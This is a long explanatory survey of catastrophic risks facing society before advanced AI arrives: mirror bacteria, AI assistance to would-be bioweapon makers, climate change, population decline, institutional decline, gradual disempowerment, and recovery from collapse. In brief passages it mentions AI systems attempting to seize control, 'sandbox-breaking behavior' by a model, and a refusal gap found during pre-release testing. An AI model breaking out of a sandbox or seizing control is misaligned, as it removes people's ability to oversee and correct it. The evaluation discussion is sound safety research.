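In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might not respond to mirror-image molecules. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria either. If mirror bacteria could live on nutrients in the environment, they could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals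 and crops. A remote island would be a poor refuge because the bacteria could also destroy its food supply.

Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, but it may become possible in the coming decades, according to Think Global Health. The United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted in Science Focus, concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make one was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

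Scientists responded to the warning unusually fast. According to Think Global Health, no researcher is known to still have the long-term goal of creating mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that meetings at Asilomar in California and the Institut Pasteur in Paris won the support of hundreds of scientists, ethicists and security experts, but that governments had not yet made policy commitments. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reviews the response a year after the warning.

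Researchers would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, since mirror proteins, which may make useful medicines, don't require a living mirror cell. Deciding which research to allow is harder, because work on the parts of a mirror cell also brings the whole organism closer. A voluntary halt binds only those who agree with it, so it would be much safer to have laws in place before the technical obstacles disappear.

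### A trial with 153 novices

AI could increase the biological danger by giving more people the skills to make a pathogen. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described research on this as immature and often speculative. The best evidence since then comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested people in an actual laboratory.

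The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus. Half had only the internet. The other half also had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Neither group got instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

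Only 5.2% of the language-model group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These figures represent four and five people, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the language-model group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could also have been chance. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.6.

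The trial was too small for such a hard task. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without language models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore provides good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

How much later models might help depends on why these ones helped so little. One reason is that laboratory work involves knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as what healthy cells look like. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Homeland Security Newswire reports that a later analysis of the transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Better models could correct these mistakes much sooner than they could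 teach novices the manual skills.

### What the forecasters expect from AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put it at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also required DNA suppliers to screen their orders and AI companies kept their models proprietary and hard to misuse. The forecasts were for 2028, and the last column of the table shows the cumulative risk if each held for 25 years.

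| Situation | Median expert's yearly risk | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 7% |
| AI reaches the specified capabilities | 1.5% | 31% |
| The same capabilities, with safeguards | 0.4% | 10% |

Most of the experts had not expected AI to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by the spring of 2025, so the 1.5% figure seemed to apply. Yet o3 was also among the models in Hong's trial, where the novices gained little measurable benefit, so a virology test is evidently a poor substitute for watching people work in a laboratory.

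The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the trial's result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters did better than the specialists, and that most participants slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after learning the result. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, the risk of an outbreak would only double. Besides laboratory skill, an attacker would still need a motive, materials and the ability to stay hidden.

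None of these figures can be used directly to calculate the chance that society stays intact, because Covid killed at least 250 times as many people as the study's threshold and society kept going. If, for illustration, one in twenty such epidemics grew large enough to disable society, the 1.5% would become 0.075% a year. That is slightly below the 0.1–0.5% range that seemed reasonable for all non-AI catastrophes together, but large enough to matter over a long wait.

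### How the developers classify their models

AI companies publish a "system card" describing their safety tests with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

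Anthropic came to the same verdict on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes passages describing an exercise in which expert teams used the model on demanding research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Thezvi agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic never specified what result would have changed it. This is a serious weakness, because without a stated test it is easy to put off deciding that a model has crossed the threshold.

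OpenAI has reached a similar position on its two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, which it released in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that both meet its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. Under the safety framework OpenAI adopted in 2025, a High model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and a model at the next level, Critical, could help experts create dangerous new ones.

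Two specialists in pandemic science tried to get new ideas for threats from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed, and concluded that it was weak at producing them (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found no distinct jump in biological capability. It did find a gap in the model's own refusals in one early version, which OpenAI had apparently missed and then closed before release.

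### Why the trial and the classifications differ

Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their models as capable of helping a novice, but the only large trial found that AI gave novices little help. The most obvious explanation is that the trial ended in August 2025, more than a year before the newest models appeared. Nobody has published a comparable trial since.

They also assess different things. Hong and colleagues measured the average effect on paid novices, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A company has to consider the most capable and determined of its many users, some of whom are experienced scientists. Under its framework, OpenAI also compares its models with the tools available in 2021, whereas the trial's control group had the internet of 2025. A model could therefore count as meaningful help under the framework even if it adds little to what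 people can find with a good search engine.

The consequences of error also differ. A scientist who claims an effect needs evidence that it exists, while a company can reasonably adopt safeguards because it can't rule the danger out. "High" and "CB-1" are best read as decisions to take precautions, not as evidence that novices can now make weapons.

AI may help trained researchers more than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the novices in the trial often could not. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026) reports five cases in *Anthropic report*. Such research may also have a peaceful purpose, so the cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

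Specialised AI trained on genetic sequences is another concern. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete virus genomes, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect only bacteria, and designing one that spreads among people would be a different and harder problem. But the result shows that AI can now help design viruses as well as give advice. There is no public evidence, however, that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project by itself, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges.

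### AI as a defence

The same abilities could make pandemics less likely or less deadly. For example, laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or patients' samples, and AI can help detect pathogens in it that nobody was looking for. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found thirty days sooner is one sixty-fourth of the size.

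AI can also help design vaccines and treatments, but design is often the fastest step. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. AI will help more if it finds vaccines that work against whole families of viruses before an outbreak, or speeds up trials and manufacturing.

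Screening DNA orders can stop an attack before it begins. Many researchers buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can check each order and customer against known dangers. AI could help disguise a dangerous sequence. Microsoft researchers found in 2025 that screening software missed some toxins that AI had redesigned, and they worked with the software's makers on an update that caught most of them. Suppliers who don't screen are a larger weakness, because they make everyone else's screening less useful. The United States recently imposed new rules on DNA orders, and biosecurity experts gave them qualified praise.

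Governments and AI companies have begun to fund biological defence. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in the form of access to their models. According to the government's announcement, carried in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments.

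### When attack spreads faster than defence

Even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers, there may be a dangerous period first. A new capability can reach millions of people on the day a company releases a model, but defences take longer. Vaccines have to go through trials, screening laws have to pass in many countries, and detection networks need equipment, staff and funding that lasts beyond the next election.

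The institute forecasts a 1.5% annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic without the safeguards, or about 7% over five years. With the safeguards in place from the beginning, the chance falls to 0.4% a year, or about 2% over five years. By this rough estimate, delaying the safeguards by five years would add about five percentage points to the risk, even if they worked perfectly afterwards.

Physical obstacles may hold attackers back for part of that time, as they did the novices in the trial, but it is uncertain how long those obstacles will last. Turner describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human guidance. If automated laboratories become common and poorly supervised, an attacker's lack of practical skill will matter less.

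Developers can narrow the gap by giving defenders better access than everyone else. Anthropic releases the same underlying model in two forms. Fable, which anyone can use, blocks most biology research tasks, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). This slows some legitimate research, since Fable may block harmless work by scientists who lack special access. It also helps only until somebody publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download. Users can remove that model's safeguards, so protection will then depend on DNA screening, detection and medicine.

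## Climate change, population decline and weakening institutions

A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could disable a society within months. Climate change, population decline and weakening institutions act over years or even centuries, and for most of that time society keeps functioning, though less well. They are therefore more likely to make society less competent by the time advanced AI arrives than to disable it before then.

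A mild but nearly certain decline in a society's competence could do as much harm as an unlikely disaster. If weaker institutions lowered the hypothetical 80% chance that an intact society handles AI well to 75%, the loss would equal that from a 12.5% chance of a disabling catastrophe. Even at a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of such a catastrophe during a 25-year wait would be lower, at about 11.8%. Nobody has measured how much competence societies are losing.

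### Climate change

Human activity released greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as in 2024. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the United Nations' annual emissions report. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. The extra heat makes heatwaves, droughts and heavy rain more severe, and these kill people and damage harvests, homes and power supplies.

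The table compares the UN report's projections for 2100, as given in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), with those in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| What governments do | UN report | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C (range 2.2–3.4°C) |
| Meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
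| Meet every target, including net zero | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

In 2015, existing policies were projected to cause about 3.6°C of warming, according to NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025). Most of the improvement since then came before 2021. The tracker's projection rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C this year, mainly because of better data. A co-author of the UN report attributes its worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and to revised figures for past emissions (NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026)).

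Warming is slow compared with the pace of AI progress that most forecasts expect. Five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, so a six-year wait for advanced AI would add little more than 0.1°C, and a 24-year wait about half a degree. Cutting emissions can do little to change the climate during a short transition, though it matters greatly for what comes later. Preparing for the present climate would help sooner. Climate Action Tracker puts heat-related deaths in Europe last summer at more than 50,000.

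*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and ten colleagues, argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. It called for studies of how warming could cause mass deaths through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and of how one failure could lead to another. In one of its examples, about 30 million people lived in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. With high emissions and rapid population growth, that number would reach two billion by 2070, including people in countries with nuclear weapons or laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

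Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate research already relied too heavily on implausibly high emissions. They were right that the world has moved away from the worst emissions scenarios. But a study can assume extreme warming and still examine only the yield of one crop, not how hungry people and their governments would respond. In 2023, Kemp's co-author Timothy Lenton and other researchers estimated that even 2.7°C of warming would expose about two billion people to the same heat late in the century.

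By most estimates, climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that the planet would have to warm by 11–12°C before most of the places where people now live became, at times, too hot and humid to survive in without cooling. That is about four times the current projection, and cooler regions would remain habitable even then. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that many coastal and upland areas would stay below the limit with 20°C of warming. Warming also takes decades, which gives people time to move and change what they grow.

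One proposed response to climate change could make another catastrophe worse. Aircraft could spread reflective particles in the stratosphere to offset part of the warming, but the flights would have to continue for as long as the greenhouse gases remained. If a war or pandemic stopped them for long enough, most of the offset warming would arrive within a few years, when the survivors were least able to cope with it.

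### Population decline

*The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the economist Charles Jones, examines how falling birth rates could affect innovation. People discover ideas, and anyone can use an idea once it exists, so a growing population keeps raising living standards. If the population shrinks towards zero, the flow of new ideas shrinks with it and living standards level off.

Suppose that knowledge grows at a rate $g$ today and that the population falls at a constant rate $\eta$. In Jones's simplest model, the stock of knowledge never exceeds $e^{g/\eta}$ times its present level. With $g$ at 2% and $\eta$ at 1%, that limit is about 7.4 times. If each new idea is also harder to find than the last, the limit becomes

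$$\left(1+\frac{\beta g}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly discovery gets harder. With $\beta$ at 3, a value Jones takes from evidence on research productivity, knowledge never even doubles.

Robin Hanson, another economist, reaches a similar conclusion on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. He expects innovation to nearly stop for several centuries, until small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, have replaced most of today's population. Many of these groups are wary of modern technology, so he doesn't assume the old rate of progress would return.

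The process would be very slow. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. If it then fell by 1% a year, it would take another seventy years to halve. Countries could also offset the decline for decades by training a larger share of their people as researchers. If AI learns to do research, the number of human researchers matters much less, as Jones recognised. Population decline is therefore mainly a danger if advanced AI takes far longer to arrive than most forecasters expect.

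Ageing affects a country sooner than population decline does, as pensions and care take up more of the government's budget while fewer workers pay for them. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster installed more industrial robots, so an ageing country may be keen to adopt AI before having good rules for it.

### Democracy and cooperation between states

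Institutions can weaken much faster than populations shrink. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its 2025 report, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. It found 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic. Countries usually become more autocratic when an elected government takes control of courts, broadcasters and election officials one at a time, which can take less than a decade.

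Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned this view in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at facts that need little expert judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. News coverage may have made experts more pessimistic. But a government can weaken courts and the press well before it stops losing elections, so Little and Meng's evidence is stronger against a collapse of democracy than against a gradual decline.

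Democratic decline is only a rough guide to how well a country would handle AI. An autocracy can restrict a technology quickly if its leader wants to. But it is worse than a democracy at exposing its leader's mistakes, because officials and journalists have reason to keep quiet. Other countries also find it harder to check whether an autocracy is keeping its promises.

Cooperation between states has declined more visibly. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records begin in 1946. The World Trade Organization has had no working appeals body since 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The decline isn't uniform, since members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, though without the United States. An agreement on advanced AI without the United States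 would leave out many of the leading developers.

### How AI could loosen people's hold on institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that AI could itself weaken institutions, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. It observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people need.

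Governments depend on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed the country with machines could ignore its citizens more safely. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so can give its people less say.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Governments could protect workers, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying against it. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization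 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which capable AI leads to lost jobs and then to people being unable to pay for food. It concludes that much of the protection has to come late in the sequence, from managing AI's spread and meeting people's basic needs.

The comparison with oil also gives reason for hope. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. But oil has never replaced nearly all of a country's workers and soldiers. If Norway is a good guide, the state of a country's institutions before AI arrives could determine whether its people keep control, which makes the present decline more worrying.

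### What has happened to jobs

The first step in this argument is the easiest to check. Three studies from 2025 found little or no general loss of jobs:

- Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, compared the mix of American occupations before and after ChatGPT. In the 33 months after its release, the mix changed only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and some of the change had begun earlier.
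- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.
- Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records. Overall employment was still growing, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

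The fall in employment among young workers might have other causes, such as higher interest rates or overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it remained when they compared workers within the same firm. If AI is the cause, the fall fits what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls anticipatory disinvestment. Employers have less reason to train beginners for a job they expect AI to do soon, so a few years later there are fewer experienced people to compete with the AI or check its work.

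None of the AI systems covered by these studies could do nearly everything a worker can, so the studies are little help in predicting what happens once AI can. They do show that institutions were not yet dealing with mass unemployment caused by AI.

### Gradual erosion and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "accumulative" risk, in which slow erosion ends in an irreversible collapse, from "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence with harmful goals abruptly seizes control. A shock unrelated to AI, such as a war or a pandemic, could trigger an accumulative collapse.

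Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, nobody trusts official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

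The claim that society could never recover is the scenario's weak point. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that failures spread further in the modern world because it is far more connected. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why survivors couldn't rebuild. The scenario is more convincing as a way the transition to advanced AI could go wrong than as a complete route to existential catastrophe, since a society in that condition would manage the technology badly even if power were restored within a week.

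Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the damage. People who lose jobs or privacy usually organise. They vote, strike, sue and sometimes riot, so he thinks a steady decline without serious opposition is unlikely. Kulveit's group anticipated part of this objection, and expects AI to make protest less effective because a government could predict unrest and stop it early, and strikes lose their force when machines can do the work.

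Which side is right may depend on timing, because opposition works best while employers still need workers and the police are still human. Jedlička adds that fear of what AI is about to do could cause great upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. That upheaval might prevent gradual disempowerment but leave a country too divided to govern AI well.

### Several stresses at once

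Historians and social scientists use the word "polycrisis" for crises that worsen one another. Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) separate slow stresses, such as warming or debt, from the sudden events that set off a crisis. One stress can weaken several systems at once, and a crisis in one system can start a crisis in another. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, for example, restricted the supply of oil and gas. Because manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, such an energy crisis can also raise food prices.

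Connections between crises make bad combinations much more likely. Suppose that three crises each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, all three happen together with a probability of 0.1%. If each crisis that has already happened raises the chance of the next to 30%, the probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.9\%,$$

nine times as high. However, crises can also offset each other. Emissions fell in 2020 because people travelled less, and the loss of Russian gas in 2022 led European countries to build renewable power faster. Someone who lists only the harmful connections will overestimate the danger.

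A crop failure might weaken AI governance through the following chain of events. The evidence is good for the first three links, mixed for the fourth and almost absent for the last.

1. **Heat and drought ruin harvests in a major growing region.** Russia lost about a third of its grain harvest this way in 2010. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues (2025) estimated that each further degree of warming would cost the world about 120 calories per person per day, even after farmers had adapted. Failures in several regions at once are rarer and harder to predict.
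2. **Exporting countries keep their grain, and prices jump.** Russia banned wheat exports in August 2010. Will Martin and Kym Anderson (2012) attributed about 45% of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices, to governments that restricted exports or cut import taxes to protect their own consumers.
3. **Expensive food causes unrest.** Marc Bellemare (2015) found that rising food prices increased unrest worldwide between 1990 and 2011. Many countries facing the same prices stayed calm, so prices are only one of the causes.
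4. **People flee, and politics hardens in the countries that receive them.** On Greek islands where many refugees landed in 2015, the far-right party Golden Dawn gained about two percentage points (Dinas and colleagues, 2019). But Andreas Steinmayr (2021) found that Austrian towns where refugees stayed became less likely to vote for the far right.
5. **Preoccupied and mistrustful governments regulate AI poorly and can't agree on limits.** No study has tested this. The nearest precedent is the Covid pandemic, which stopped the inspections under New START.

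If the harvest fails and each of the four later links in the chain has a 50% chance of holding, AI governance suffers in about one case in sixteen. That is a modest risk from any single crop failure. But many other events, such as a banking crisis or a disputed election, can also lead to the last link, which most needs study.

### Whether institutions can keep up

Modern societies have absorbed very large shocks. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% the following year. The European Union's AI Act provides a direct test of the chain above. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and legislators passed it in 2024 despite Russia's invasion of Ukraine, soaring food and gas prices, and the arrival of more than four million refugees.

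This is good evidence that a rich and well-organised group of countries can govern AI despite one severe crisis. It is weaker evidence about poorer countries or about several crises in a row. Governments borrow heavily to get through each crisis, which leaves them less room to borrow for the next. Economic output can also recover while trust does not, as happened between China and the United States after Covid.

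*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a more general reason for confidence. They think AI will change society as electricity did, through slow adoption by many organisations. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Four in ten American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan estimated that AI's transformative effects would take decades.

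*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls adapting to AI a serious challenge for institutions, because its effects will be hard to foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means spreading defences through society so that it can cope with many kinds of harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they warn that governments that neglect resilience may have to restrict who can build powerful AI. They consider that policy fragile because all protection depends on one barrier.

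The jobs forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* has held up better than many others. Even oliviahelens, who criticises the paper in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks it is probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on AI, but an AI company can use its newest model for research on the day it is ready. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore doesn't prevent the rapid progress inside a few companies that forecasts with the shortest timelines predict.

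Slow adoption would also give the other slow dangers more time to do damage. It would not refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the paper's argument depends mainly on how completely AI replaces people, whether that takes ten years or fifty. A slower process would give citizens more time to notice and object, which would help if they can still vote out a government that ignores them.

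## What a catastrophe short of extinction would do to later AI development

Survivors of a global catastrophe might handle advanced AI better or worse than today's society would, depending on how much technology they had lost, what they still knew about AI, and what kind of governments they had.

### Whether civilisation would recover

William MacAskill estimates that even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left eight million alive, the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology would be well over 95%.

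In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez asked whether people could survive the failure of the world's food, water and power systems. MacAskill advised her on the project, so their views are not fully independent. The table lists her three cases.

| Killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
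|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

At first the survivors could live on what remained in shops and warehouses, which would give them between a year and a decade to learn to farm. One to two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how. Their knowledge would be valuable, because even fit and well-supplied people can starve if they don't know how to get food where they are. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had long known how to hunt.

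The survivors would also live in many separate places. Suppose that eight million people form 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is $0.99^{800}$, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez acknowledges that the result depends on this assumption. If there were a 5% chance of a winter so severe that no group could survive it, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

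Rebuilding industry would be harder than staying alive. In an unfinished draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez observes that farming began independently in several regions, so people would probably invent it again if they lost it. The industrial revolution happened only once, which is very little evidence for how likely it would be to happen again, and historians disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close. If only one history in ten would have produced industry as soon as Britain did, the average wait between farming and industry would be about 90,000 years.

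Survivors would have less coal that was easy to mine than the Victorians had, but they would have books to read and engines to take apart. Rodriguez's best guess was that recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range went up to 33,000. She put the odds of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%, but that calculation counts only the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone first. It leaves out the possibility that people survive for a very long time without reindustrialising. When she published the draft, more than two years after making these estimates, she was more worried about that possibility, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for millennia.

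Luke Kemp is much gloomier in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), his history of societal collapse. When an ancient empire fell, many of its subjects could feed themselves without it. The International Environment Forum argues similarly that people now depend on global infrastructure and that elites who turn to violence as their power slips have nuclear weapons, so the next collapse will be global, swift and irreversible. These are good reasons to expect a collapse worse than Rome's, but only weak reasons to think that nobody could ever rebuild.

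In his chapter on recovery in the collection *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), Haydn Belfield takes a position between the two. He thinks a permanent collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out, and that the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.

### Sisyphus risk

In *Rerunning the Time of Perils* (December 2025), MacAskill argues that a catastrophe that kills billions of people could matter for humanity's distant future even if recovery is likely. He wrote the paper in about a day with heavy use of AI and published it as a draft for comment. The "time of perils" is the idea that existential risk is unusually high now and will become very low if humanity gets through the present period. MacAskill points out that humanity might get through the arrival of advanced AI and then suffer a catastrophe that sets technology back by at least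 a century. The survivors' descendants would then have to develop advanced AI again. He calls the extra danger Sisyphus risk, after the figure in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder up a hill.

Let $p$ be the probability of an existential catastrophe on the first attempt. Let $q$ be the probability that a catastrophic setback follows if humanity avoids one. Suppose that there is at most one setback, and that the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. An existential catastrophe can then happen on the first attempt, with probability $p$. Otherwise humanity has to succeed at first, suffer a setback and fail on the second attempt, which has probability $(1-p) \times q \times p$. The total is

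$$p + (1-p)qp.$$

MacAskill uses Ord's total of about 17% for $p$ and assumes 10% for $q$. The second term is then $0.83 \times 0.1 \times 0.17$, or 1.4%, which raises the total risk from 17% to about 18.4%, a small correction given how rough the estimate is.

The correction can be much larger for a single cause. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that nuclear war causes a setback after advanced AI arrives, and a 10% risk of existential catastrophe on the next attempt. The indirect risk is then $0.05 \times 0.1$, or 0.5%, which raises the total risk from nuclear war to 0.6%, six times Ord's figure. A similar calculation for pandemics, with a 10% chance of a setback, adds one percentage point to Ord's 3.3%.

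These inputs look high. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave an 8% chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Few such wars would return the whole world to the technology of the 1920s, and some would come before advanced AI. If one in ten caused such a setback after advanced AI arrived, the chance of that setback would be 0.8%, and the indirect risk would be 0.08%. Nuclear war's share would then nearly double rather than increase sixfold.

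MacAskill also describes setbacks that AI could cause. People might defeat an attempt by AI systems to seize control, but lose the electricity grid in the fighting. Or a frightened public might ban advanced AI while birth rates kept falling, until there were too few skilled people to maintain modern industry. One reader of the draft doubted the second scenario, because groups with many children would gradually replace those without.

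### More than one setback

The survivors might suffer another setback after their second attempt, and then another. Let $E$ be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. On each attempt it fails outright with probability $p$. With probability $(1-p)q$ it succeeds but then suffers a setback, which returns it to the start with the same $E$ ahead of it. Therefore

$$E = p + (1-p)qE, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)q}.$$

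With $p$ at 17% and $q$ at 10%, $E$ is 18.5%, barely higher than with one setback. If $q$ is 50%, $E$ rises to 29% and humanity makes 1.7 attempts on average. If $q$ is close to 100%, humanity keeps trying until an attempt destroys it.

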